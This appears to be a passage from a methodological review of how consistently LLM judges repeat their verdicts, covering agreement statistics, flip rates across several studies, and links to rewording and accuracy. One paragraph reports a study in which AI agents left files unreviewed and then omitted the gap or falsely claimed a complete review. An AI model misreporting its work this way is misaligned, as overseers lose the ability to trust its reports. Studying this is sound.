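Here $\bar Q$ is the mean pairwise disagreement within scenarios, and $Q_{\text{all}}$ is the pairwise disagreement after pooling all the verdicts in the dataset. For scenarios A, B and C together, $\bar Q = 0.578$ and $Q_{\text{all}} = 0.754$, so alpha is 0.23. Fleiss' kappa has the same form except that its chance term also pairs each verdict with itself, which makes kappa 0.21. The difference disappears in a large dataset.

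Alpha is 1 when runs always agree within a scenario and 0 when two runs on one scenario disagree as often as two runs picked from anywhere in the dataset. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two categories and match on six. The observed disagreement is 0.4. Of the 20 judgments, 14 are 0s and 6 are 1s, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.442, and alpha is only 0.095.

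Alpha can also take account of order, though not as ordinal spread does. Its interval version squares the distance between grades. Its ordinal version bases the distance between two grades on how many verdicts in the dataset fall between them, so adding scenarios to the test set can change the distance between a 2 and a 4. In Krippendorff's example with four observers and twelve items, alpha for the same data is 0.743 when the categories are treated as unordered, 0.815 in the ordinal version and 0.849 in the interval version.

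Alpha cannot describe the stability of a single scenario. If the dataset contains only one scenario, the pairs of verdicts within it are the same as the pairs in the pool, so alpha is 0 for any mixture of verdicts, whether the judge split 9–1 or 5–5. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use normalised entropy over 15 runs to measure the uncertainty of each dilemma, and kappa to measure the agreement between different ways of asking for a verdict over a whole sample.

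### When nearly every verdict is the same

The chance correction causes problems when one verdict dominates, as "harmless" might in a safety test of a well-behaved chatbot. Suppose a judge grades 100 transcripts twice each as harmless or harmful, and the two runs agree on 96 transcripts and differ on four. Two different test sets could both produce these counts.

| Test set | Both "harmless" | Both "harmful" | Runs differ | Mean pairwise disagreement | Alpha |
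|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 48 | 48 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Skewed | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The judge repeats its verdict equally often in both sets. But in the skewed set, 98% of all verdicts are "harmless", so two verdicts picked at random from the pool would disagree only 3.9% of the time. The observed disagreement rate of 4% is no better than that.

If every run on every scenario returns the same verdict, alpha is undefined, because it divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement and both are 0. If exactly one run differs, alpha is 0, however large the dataset. A judge that graded 1,000 transcripts ten times each and returned "no harm" in all but one of the 10,000 runs would therefore score 0, which Krippendorff describes as the absence of reliability.

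Statisticians have known this as the "kappa paradox" for decades. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case with high observed agreement and a negative kappa. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* reports very low values for some agreement coefficients, including Fleiss' kappa, despite high agreement among three raters of animal welfare. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, calculations of Cohen's kappa for two raters show that the effect becomes evident once the prevalence passes 60%.

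Whether this is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the skewed set, every "harmful" verdict fell on a transcript that the other run called harmless, so the 200 verdicts give no evidence that the judge can pick out a harmful transcript. An alpha near 0 correctly reflects this. But it doesn't mean that the verdicts change often, since they change only 4% of the time.

Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to skew because it estimates chance agreement differently. It gives 0.96 for the skewed set and 0.92 for the balanced one. Under heavy skew it stays close to the raw agreement, so it adds very little for an evaluator who already has the mean pairwise disagreement.

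The mix of verdicts in the test set affects kappa even at moderate values. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts matched 67.6% of the time between structured ways of asking, with a kappa of 0.55, which implies chance agreement of about 28%. That is plausible because the sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, as assigned in one model's first run. If the verdicts had been skewed enough to raise chance agreement to 60%, the same 67.6% would have given a kappa of 0.19.

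Another objection to kappa, from Ayyagari, is that a single average mixes the close calls, where verdicts change, with the easy items, where they don't. The objection applies equally to mean pairwise disagreement. A mean of 0.04 could come from a judge that is slightly inconsistent on every scenario, or from one that chooses at random between two verdicts on 8% of scenarios and is consistent on the rest. Only per-scenario figures can distinguish the two.

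## How much do LLM verdicts vary in published studies?

Three papers report a "flip rate" for repeated verdicts, but each defines it differently. Ayyagari uses pairwise disagreement, Larsen uses the share of scenarios whose verdict ever changed, and Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses one minus the modal share. If a test set contained only scenario A, with its six 2s and four 3s, the flip rate would be 53% by the first definition, 100% by the second and 40% by the third.

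The experiments differ too, because some researchers gave a judge exactly the same text several times, while others also changed the order of the answers or generated new ones.

### The same text judged again

Ayyagari ran the largest of the re-judging experiments. Ten chatbots answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks used to rank language models. Each judge compared every stored answer with a reference answer ten times at temperature zero, giving a verdict of A, B or tie each time.

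| Judge | Arena-Hard: pairwise disagreement | Arena-Hard: ever changed | AlpacaEval 2: pairwise disagreement | AlpacaEval 2: ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 5.29% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 9.71% | 24.1% |

(For the Claude judges, the "ever changed" figures come from dividing the overall disagreement by Ayyagari's figure for disagreement on the comparisons that changed.)

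On each benchmark, the noisiest judge disagreed with itself about 40 times as often as the steadiest, although all the judges ran on the same cloud platform. A typical rate for "LLM judges" would therefore mean very little. Ayyagari can't tell whether the gap between Gemini and Claude comes from the models or from how the platform runs them.

Gemini's changes mostly cancelled out when Ayyagari added up the verdicts to rank the chatbots. All ten re-runs gave the same top one, top three and top five, though two Llama models in the middle of the ranking swapped places in four of them. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, more than half of the pairs of re-runs gave different top threes on Arena-Hard.

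In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge harder texts to read, which were reports by AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). Each agent had been asked to review a collection of files, and in 774 cases it left at least one unopened. For each of these cases, Claude Opus 4.8 read the report and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.

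The team had the judge label each of the 774 reports eight times from identical input. All eight verdicts agreed on 705 reports (91.1%), and the mean modal share was 0.977. In 43 of the other 69 reports, the verdicts disagreed on whether the agent had made a false claim or only left something out. The paper's main result combines those two labels as "misleading", so most of the instability doesn't affect it. The misleading share was 80.4% in the original single verdicts. Redrawing one of the eight verdicts for each report gave an average of 81.1%, with a 95% interval from 80.5% to 81.7%. The original figure is just outside that interval, which may mean the judge behaved slightly differently the first time, but the difference is under one percentage point.

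Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much less stable verdicts. They ran three open models three times on each text with random sampling on, and measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On SummaC, the model judges whether a summary is consistent with its article, and on MT-Bench it picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie.

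| Judge | Alpha on SummaC (2 labels) | Alpha on MT-Bench (3 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of these reaches 0.8, Haldar and Hockenmaier's threshold for good agreement. They tried up to ten runs in early experiments and saw no significant effect on alpha. This is expected, because alpha is built from pairwise disagreement, which has no bias that depends on the number of runs.

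The same judges also graded summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and all three had low agreement with themselves on fluency. Some of this may be due to alpha rather than the judges, since alpha can be low when most verdicts are the same, as they would be if most of the summaries were fluent.

Alpha can't be compared directly with the percentages in the other papers, but Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of MT-Bench items. When three runs don't all agree, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so Qwen 3's pairwise disagreement was at least $0.387 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 26\%$, about five times Gemini's in Ayyagari's experiment. Random sampling probably explains part of the gap, since Ayyagari's judges ran at temperature zero, but the models and texts also differed.

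With sampling switched off, the three judges' accuracy against human labels on SummaC fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points. In each case the fall was no larger than the standard deviation between single runs, so this is weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's warning that switching sampling off makes the judges less accurate.

### When more than the judge varies

Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two stored responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks, at the default temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that judge's most common verdict on the task (one minus the modal share). Yagubyan deliberately picked responses of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten when the judges scored them separately, and describes the experiment as a stress test.

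The paper's estimate that roughly one in seven evaluations would change if re-run is too low. One in seven is the chance that a single run differs from the most common verdict, and two runs disagree with each other more often than that. For example, if a judge gives one verdict in 86% of runs and another in 14%, two runs will disagree about 24% of the time.

Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses, so the input varied between runs. The paper uses "A" both for a particular response and for whichever one came first, and under either meaning, shuffling can make a consistent judge appear to change its verdict. If A is a particular response, a judge that always prefers the first one shown will split evenly between A and B. If A is the response shown first, so will a judge that always prefers the same response. Some of the 13–14% may therefore reflect a consistent preference rather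 than fragility.

GPT-4.1-mini's worst task had a flip rate of 56%, which Yagubyan calls worse than a fair 50/50 split. That rate isn't especially strange with three possible verdicts. The most common verdict got 22 of the 50 votes, compared with about 17 in an even three-way split.

Verdicts varied the most in Larsen's experiment. Four small open models answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response once as refuse, partial or comply. In the October 2026 revision of the paper, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the label changed at least once on 18.4% of requests for Gemma 3 12B and on 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B, with the other two models in between. The mean modal share was between 0.938 and 0.965.

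The flip rates at each temperature come from only five runs.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Higher temperatures made the labels less stable, though for Qwen 3 the effect levelled off above 0.3. Even at temperature zero, between one in twenty and one in eight requests changed label.

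Some of those changes came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. For 643 requests, Llama's five responses at temperature zero were identical, so any difference in their labels came from the judge. It gave mixed labels on one of these requests. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses for 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine. The same judge with the same instructions was therefore unstable on 0.2% of these Llama requests and 5.8% of the Qwen ones, so a judge's stability on one chatbot's answers is a poor guide to its stability on another's.

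The share of requests with a changed label also depended on the judge, rising from 27.3% when Claude labelled the Llama 3.1 8B responses to 32% when Llama 3.1 70B did.

### A reference verdict that includes the runs being tested

Larsen also estimates how many runs it takes to recover the full set's majority verdict, using Llama 3.1 8B's responses and the Llama judge. With all four temperatures pooled, one run matched the 20-run majority 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1%, five runs 96.3% and ten runs 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, the comparison is with the five-run majority.

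| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

From these figures, Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher temperatures and ten when pooling temperatures. The target is agreement above 97%.

The runs being tested also helped decide the reference verdict, which inflates their agreement with it. Apart from ties, the chance that one of the five runs matches their majority is their modal share, so the one-run column is the mean modal share and has the same upward bias. The overlap is larger in the three-run column, because three runs are already a majority of the five.

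For the judge that splits 60/40 between two verdicts, the majority of three runs drawn from a set of five matches that set's majority 83% of the time, but matches the majority of five new runs only 55% of the time. The overlap makes little difference for requests that the model nearly always refuses, so Larsen's averages may not be far off. But the unstable requests are the ones that need extra runs, and the recommended numbers of runs are probably too low for those.

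The same applies when Smyth and colleagues say that a single verdict matches the eight-run majority 97.7% of the time, which restates their mean modal share. Yagubyan estimates that 11 runs recover the 50-run majority with 95% probability. That estimate has a milder form of the same flaw, because 11 runs are a smaller part of 50.

### The three statistics on real counts

Larsen reports the full counts for three unstable requests, so we can compute all three statistics for them. The labels are ordered from refuse to comply. With three labels, the entropy is divided by $\ln 3$, and the largest possible distance between two verdicts is 2.

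| Request | Refuse | Partial | Comply | Modal share | Normalised entropy | Ordinal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.843 | 0.635 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 | **0.45** | **0.920** | 0.735 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.909 | **0.755** |

For the copyrighted passage, the cumulative proportions are 0.5 for refuse and 0.85 for refuse or partial, so the ordinal spread is $2(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.15) = 0.755$.

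The harmful instructions are the most fragile by modal share and entropy, but the copyrighted passage is the most fragile by ordinal spread. Ordinal spread counts a disagreeing pair of runs double when one run refused and the other complied. Of the 190 pairs that twenty runs make, slightly more disagree for the harmful instructions (123 against 121), but the copyrighted passage has more of the pairs that count double (30 against 24).

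The gap between these two requests is too small to rank them firmly. If one of the copyrighted passage's three "comply" verdicts had been "partial", its ordinal spread would have been 0.68, below that of the harmful instructions. The counts also combine four temperatures and 20 different responses, so they reflect the model, the judge and the settings together.

How an evaluator treats "partial" matters more than the choice of statistic. Many safety tests use only two labels. If "partial" counts as unsafe, the three requests split 2–18, 3–17 and 10–10, which makes the copyrighted passage the least stable. That request becomes the most stable if "partial" counts as safe, when the splits are 13–7, 12–8 and 17–3. Over all the requests and models, Larsen found that the share with a changed label fell from 24.9% with three labels to 17.8% when "partial" counted as unsafe and 11.4% when it counted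 as safe.

### The studies side by side

With more runs, the share of scenarios whose verdict ever changes rises and the expected modal share falls, so the reported results in the table below shouldn't be compared across rows. The last column gives pairwise disagreement, which can be compared across studies.

| Study | What was repeated | $n$ | $K$ | Reported result (**not comparable between different $n$**) | Pairwise disagreement |
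|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Judgment of the same text | 3 | 2 or 3 | Alpha 0.33–0.79 (SummaC), 0.27–0.56 (MT-Bench) | 26–39% (Qwen 3, MT-Bench) |
| Smyth and colleagues | Judgment of the same report | 8 | 3 | 91.1% unanimous, modal share 0.977 | 3–4% |
| Ayyagari | Judgment of the same answers, temperature 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.4–24.1% of comparisons ever changed | 0.1–9.7% |
| Larsen | New response, then one judgment | 20 | 3 | 18–28% of requests ever changed, modal share 0.938–0.965 | 6–10% (mean of four models) |
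| Yagubyan | Judgment of the same responses in shuffled order | 50 | 3 | One minus modal share 13.3–13.9% | 15–24% (mean of two judges) |

Only Ayyagari reports pairwise disagreement directly, and that range covers different judges and benchmarks. The other ranges are the values consistent with the published figures. For example, a mean modal share of 0.977 with 91.1% of reports unanimous doesn't determine how the verdicts on the other reports were split, but every possible set of splits gives a disagreement of roughly 3% to 4%.

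Even these percentages measure different things, because Larsen's includes variation in the chatbot's responses and Yagubyan's includes the effect of order. The studies also used different models, temperatures and tasks, so we can't tell from the table which of these made the verdicts more or less stable.

An answer's score can vary more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini score 200 answers per task ten times each at temperature zero for *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration. The standard deviation of an answer's ten scores averaged about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three different judges, the figure was between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on which quality was scored.

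### Most of the instability comes from a few scenarios

In these studies, most verdicts stayed the same, but those that changed often changed a lot, which the averages hide. Gemini never changed its verdict on about 87% of Ayyagari's comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.8 never changed its verdict on 91% of the agents' reports. On average, three-quarters of Larsen's requests kept the same label through 20 new responses.

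On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini disagreed on 4.94% of comparisons overall, but 39.6% of the time on the 12.5% of comparisons whose verdict ever changed. Tossing a coin between two verdicts would produce 50% disagreement. Of the comparisons that changed, only about a quarter had a single dissenting run out of ten, and half split 7–3 or more evenly.

If the same overall disagreement had been spread evenly across Gemini's comparisons, each run would have had about a 2.5% chance of giving the minority verdict. The verdict would then have changed at least once in ten runs on roughly 23% of comparisons, nearly twice the observed share. In most of those, only one run would have differed from the rest.

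Ayyagari's other judges had a similar level of disagreement, between 34% and 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts changed. The judges differed almost entirely in how often that happened. The 69 reports on which Claude Opus 4.8's verdict changed fit the same pattern, with an average modal share of about 0.74, or roughly six runs out of eight.

Yagubyan's results are a partial exception, because the two judges were unanimous on only 8 and 10 of the 29 tasks. However, each task was run 50 times, and a judge that departs from its usual verdict 2% of the time would be unanimous over 50 runs only 36% of the time. The median flip rates were 4% and 6%, far below the means of 13.3% and 13.9%. For each judge, the 14 least stable tasks produced more than 90% of the minority verdicts.

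The unstable scenarios are not a random selection. In Larsen's data, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material had a modal share below 0.8, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Larsen suggests that the model is unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. (These figures are rough. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword, and the unstable requests implied for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to more than the total for any of the models.)

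Missing information can also make verdicts less stable. Ayyagari had the judges score answers to follow-up questions from MT-Bench without showing them the earlier conversation, so a judge might have to grade a revision without seeing the original. Gemini changed its score at least once on 17.7% of these answers, compared with 11.4% of answers to opening questions.

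## Does instability on repetition predict anything else?

A few scenarios cause most of the instability. These could also be the scenarios where a change of wording would change the verdict, or where the verdict is wrong. If so, repeated runs would be an easy way to flag them.

### Unstable scenarios and rewording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the first possibility on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information to tell. The models judged every dilemma three times and a subset of 200 dilemmas fifteen times, which gave the normalised entropy for each dilemma in the subset.

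The models then judged edited versions of the stories. Surface edits changed an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story neutrally in the first or third person. Persuasion edits added a remark meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". In a separate test on 100 unedited stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, the part of the input that sets a model's general behaviour.

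| Model | Mean normalised entropy | Three runs not unanimous | Flips: surface | Flips: point of view | Flips: instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |
| All | – | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.5% |

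A model's stability across repeated runs is a poor predictor of how it handles other changes. GPT-4.1 was the most stable of the four models on repetition, but it changed its verdict most often when the instructions moved.

Surface edits probably do have some effect, at least on GPT-4.1, whose 7.3% flip rate is almost twice its noise floor in the third column. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use that column to conclude that surface edits do little more than a second run would, but the floor is too high for this comparison. It appears to be the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip compares two verdicts. For all the models together, pairwise disagreement could be as low as two-thirds of that share, or 5.5%.

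The effect of the point-of-view edits clearly exceeds the floor on either calculation, but some of it may not come from the change in narration. The paper's appendix gives different instructions and verdict names for the original, first-person and third-person stories, so the judge's task changed along with the story.

### Keeping the predictor apart from the outcome

Run 1 would affect both measures if we computed entropy from all 15 runs and then tested whether it predicts how often the edited stories got a different verdict from run 1. An unusual verdict in run 1 would raise the entropy, and most of the edited versions would disagree with it, so both measures would rise because of one odd draw.

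Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this by computing entropy from runs 2 to 15 and comparing the edited stories only with run 1. The correlation between entropy and flip rate was still positive for every model, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. They also fitted a curve to each model's flip counts. The predicted chance of a flip was between 15% and 25%, depending on the model, at a normalised entropy of 0.05, and between 35% and 55% at 0.4, which is about a 9–5 split over fourteen runs.

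The split removes the shared draw, but entropy would still predict flips even if no model ever responded to wording. If an edit has no effect, the judge has the same verdict distribution before and after it, so the edited story's verdict will differ from run 1 as often as two runs on the original story differ. A judge that gives one verdict 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would "flip" on 48% of such edits, while a perfectly steady judge would never flip.

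We can estimate how much of the predicted rise this explains. With five possible verdicts and entropy divided by $\ln 5$, a normalised entropy of 0.05 implies that two runs on the same text disagree about 2–3% of the time. An entropy of 0.4 implies 28–46%, depending on how the minority verdicts are spread. Repetition alone could therefore raise the flip rate by 25 points or more, while the predicted rise is only 20 to 30 points. These figures are rough because a few runs can't measure a scenario's entropy precisely and the fitted curve is an average. But they suggest that the higher flip rate on unstable dilemmas may come mostly from re-running the judge, and that the edits affect unstable dilemmas no more than others.

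At the low end of the curve, where entropy is 0.05, a second run would almost never change the verdict, but the predicted chance of a flip after an edit is still at least 15%. The average flip rate over all the content edits in the full study was 12.4%, so the 200 dilemmas may have been harder than usual. A verdict that is nearly always the same across runs can therefore still depend on how the story is told. Across the whole dataset, 37.9% of the dilemmas kept the same verdict after the surface edits but got a different one when the point of view changed.

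### Why few runs weaken the correlation

A correlation of 0.23 looks weak, but noise in the measurements always pulls a correlation towards zero. In the textbook case, where the errors are random and unrelated to the true values,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

$R_x$ is the *reliability* of the predictor, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between scenarios. $R_y$ is the reliability of the outcome. Entropy estimated from a few runs doesn't quite fit this formula because it is also too low on average, by an amount that depends on the verdict distribution. But the effect is easy to calculate for a simple test set.

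Suppose the judge splits 60/40 on half of the scenarios and 90/10 on the rest, and a scenario's flip rate correlates at 0.6 with which half it is in. The evaluator doesn't know which half each scenario is in and has to use the entropy of its runs instead.

| Runs per scenario | Correlation of estimated entropy with the true group | Observed correlation with flips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
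| 5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Using only three runs hides more than half of the relationship. An evaluator who found a correlation of 0.27 might conclude that instability on repetition barely predicts instability under rewording, when the correlation was low because there were too few runs. Noise in the outcome lowers the correlation further, and each flip rate in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test depended on a single run of the original story.

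The same reasoning makes it risky to compare the models' correlations. With fifteen runs and five verdicts, the lowest entropy above zero is 0.15, which occurs when one run differs from the other fourteen. GPT-4.1's mean was 0.043, so it must have been unanimous on at least 70% of the dilemmas. Most of its entropy values were therefore zero, which by itself limits how well they can predict anything.

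### Taking the repetition noise out

Researchers can correct for flips that come only from re-running by having the model judge each wording many times and subtracting the variation that repetition would produce. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) did this for nine models acting as AI agents in three invented workplaces. In one, the agent monitors a chemical leak and must either enter a code to stop it or wait for legal approval. The verdict is whether the agent acts. Each dilemma had five levels of seriousness, with five paraphrases at each level, and every model answered each version 100 times at temperature 0.7.

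At one level of seriousness, let $\hat p_i$ be the share of runs in which the model acts under paraphrase $i$, $\bar p$ the average over the $m$ paraphrases, and $n$ the number of runs per paraphrase. The observed variance between paraphrases is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat p_i - \bar p)^2$$

Even if wording made no difference, the $\hat p_i$ would vary by chance, with a variance of about $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$. Subtracting this leaves the variation due to wording:

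$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = \max\!\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\right)$$

If the five shares are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, their observed variance is 0.00625. With 100 runs per paraphrase, chance accounts for 0.0025 of that, leaving 0.00375, which is a standard deviation of about six percentage points. With ten runs per paraphrase, the variance expected from chance alone is 0.025, so these shares would be no evidence that wording mattered.

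Libert and colleagues average this variance over the five levels, divide it by 0.30 (the largest value $s^2$ can take with five paraphrases) and subtract the square root of the result from 1, which gives a stability score between 0 and 1. The correction subtracts slightly too much when wording strongly affects the model's choice. If a model always acts under two paraphrases and never under the other three, repetition adds no noise, but the formula still subtracts $0.24/n$. This is negligible with 100 runs but about a sixth of the variance with five. Subtracting the average of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/(n-1)$ over the paraphrases instead would avoid the problem.

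For eight of the nine models, the share of runs in which the model acted differed by more than 50 percentage points between two paraphrases of the same dilemma at the same level. The biggest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which means it acted in at most 1% of runs under one wording and at least 99% under another. Ten runs on either wording would have been unanimous at least 90% of the time. Two evaluators who each tested a different one of these wordings would therefore probably have found almost perfectly stable but opposite verdicts.

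Libert and colleagues also score what they call *decisiveness*, which is low when the model acts about half the time:

$$D = 1 - 4\,\overline{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

where the long bar is an average over the five levels. With two possible verdicts, $4p(1-p)$ is the ordinal spread, so $D$ looks like one minus the instability on repetition. It isn't, because $\bar p$ pools the paraphrases. The model that always acts under two wordings and never under the other three has $\bar p = 0.4$ and $D = 0.04$, although it would never change its verdict on any one text. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on a dilemma about disclosing a bank's data policy. Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts about half the time, but the score can't show whether the cause was chance or wording. Computing $4\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ for each paraphrase before averaging would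 separate them.

### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

If a scenario has one correct verdict, instability limits accuracy. The chance that a single run is correct can't exceed the true modal share, which is the probability of the judge's most likely verdict. A judge that splits 60/40 between two verdicts is right at most 60% of the time on that scenario. Stability doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict on every run.

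*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both properties on the same texts. Nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human average | Average absolute error | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
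| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 | +9.5 |

Both judges gave nearly the same scores on repeated runs but agreed only weakly with the human scores. The steadier judge had the larger errors. In mathematics, LLaMA's scores were almost uncorrelated with the human average (0.026).

Two judges are too few to show whether steadier judges are generally worse, and the gap between their correlations is well within the margins of error. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, and near-identical scores would be expected at a low temperature. All the answers came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, so the result may not hold for the fluent text that evaluators usually grade. The experiment also can't show whether a judge's unstable scores are its least accurate, because LLaMA's three scores differed on only about 8 answers and Qwen's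 on about 23.

A much larger audit also found highly repeatable scores that differed from human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian school essays at least three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. On a repeatability index where 1 means perfectly reproducible, nine of the judges reached 0.80 with a single run and the other three with two.

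Sunkavalli splits the variance of the scores into parts, which shows why repetition can't reveal this kind of error. The standard deviation was about 64 points for differences in overall severity between judges, 59 for disagreements between judges about particular essays, and 43 for variation between repeated runs. Averaging three runs reduces the 43 to 25 but doesn't change the other two.

Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as averaging. It removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but moved no judge's average score by more than 9 points. A judge can therefore become almost perfectly repeatable while staying about as severe as before. Two versions of a model can also both be repeatable but differ in severity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 both reached 0.80 with one run, but 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower.

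Part of the error is easy to remove with some human scores. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-graded essays to correct each judge's average offset, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from judges ranking the essays differently from the human graders, which a constant correction can't fix.

Some of that disagreement is due to noise in the human scores. The Brazilian essays have one published score each, with no record of who gave it, and noise in those scores lowers the judges' correlations with them (0.47 to 0.56), just as noisy entropy lowers a correlation with flips. Sunkavalli checked this on a set of American essays that two trained human graders had scored independently. The best judges' scores correlated with one grader's at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the essay set, while the two graders' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.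 But the graders differed in average severity by only about 1% of the scale, while the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%.

For a single judge, instability may still be a useful warning on questions with a definite answer. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, the model was right less often when its answers became more scattered from one step to the next. The ceiling on accuracy is a reason to expect this. But sending only the unstable verdicts to a human reviewer will miss every error the judge makes consistently, including a severity offset that affects nearly all of its grades.

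### When disagreement may be the right answer

The ceiling assumes that one verdict is correct, and some scenarios may not have one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read high entropy as a sign that a dilemma is open to several reasonable judgments. In one of their examples, the narrator questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When an edit added the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator, and it is hard to say which verdict was wrong.

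The pattern of flips fits this reading. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts that everyone was at fault 50.6%, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Dilemmas with no obvious culprit do seem more likely to be ambiguous. However, blaming the other party was also by far the most common verdict, at 55.6% of the total. A rare original verdict is more likely to be a chance departure from what the model usually says, and then almost any second verdict will differ from it. That would produce a gap in the same direction even if the dilemmas were unambiguous.

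The evidence would be stronger if different models reconsidered their views on the same dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked this by having another LLM mark where three models did so in their written reasoning. When one model reconsidered on a dilemma, the others did too 85.2% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how common reconsidering was overall, 45.8% in the main text and 85.6% in an appendix. If the second is right, the models coincided no more often than expected by chance. In a separate comparison, which doesn't depend on the overall rate, different models agreed on 81.7% of verdicts where there was little reconsidering and on 24.6% where there was a lot.

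Ambiguity can't fully explain the instability, because judges differ so much on identical material. Claude Haiku 4.5 was Ayyagari's steadiest judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the noisiest, though both graded the same comparisons. Haiku's steadiness doesn't make it the better judge, because it may have given the same verdict each time it saw a close comparison, in which case its repeated verdicts alone wouldn't reveal the ambiguity.

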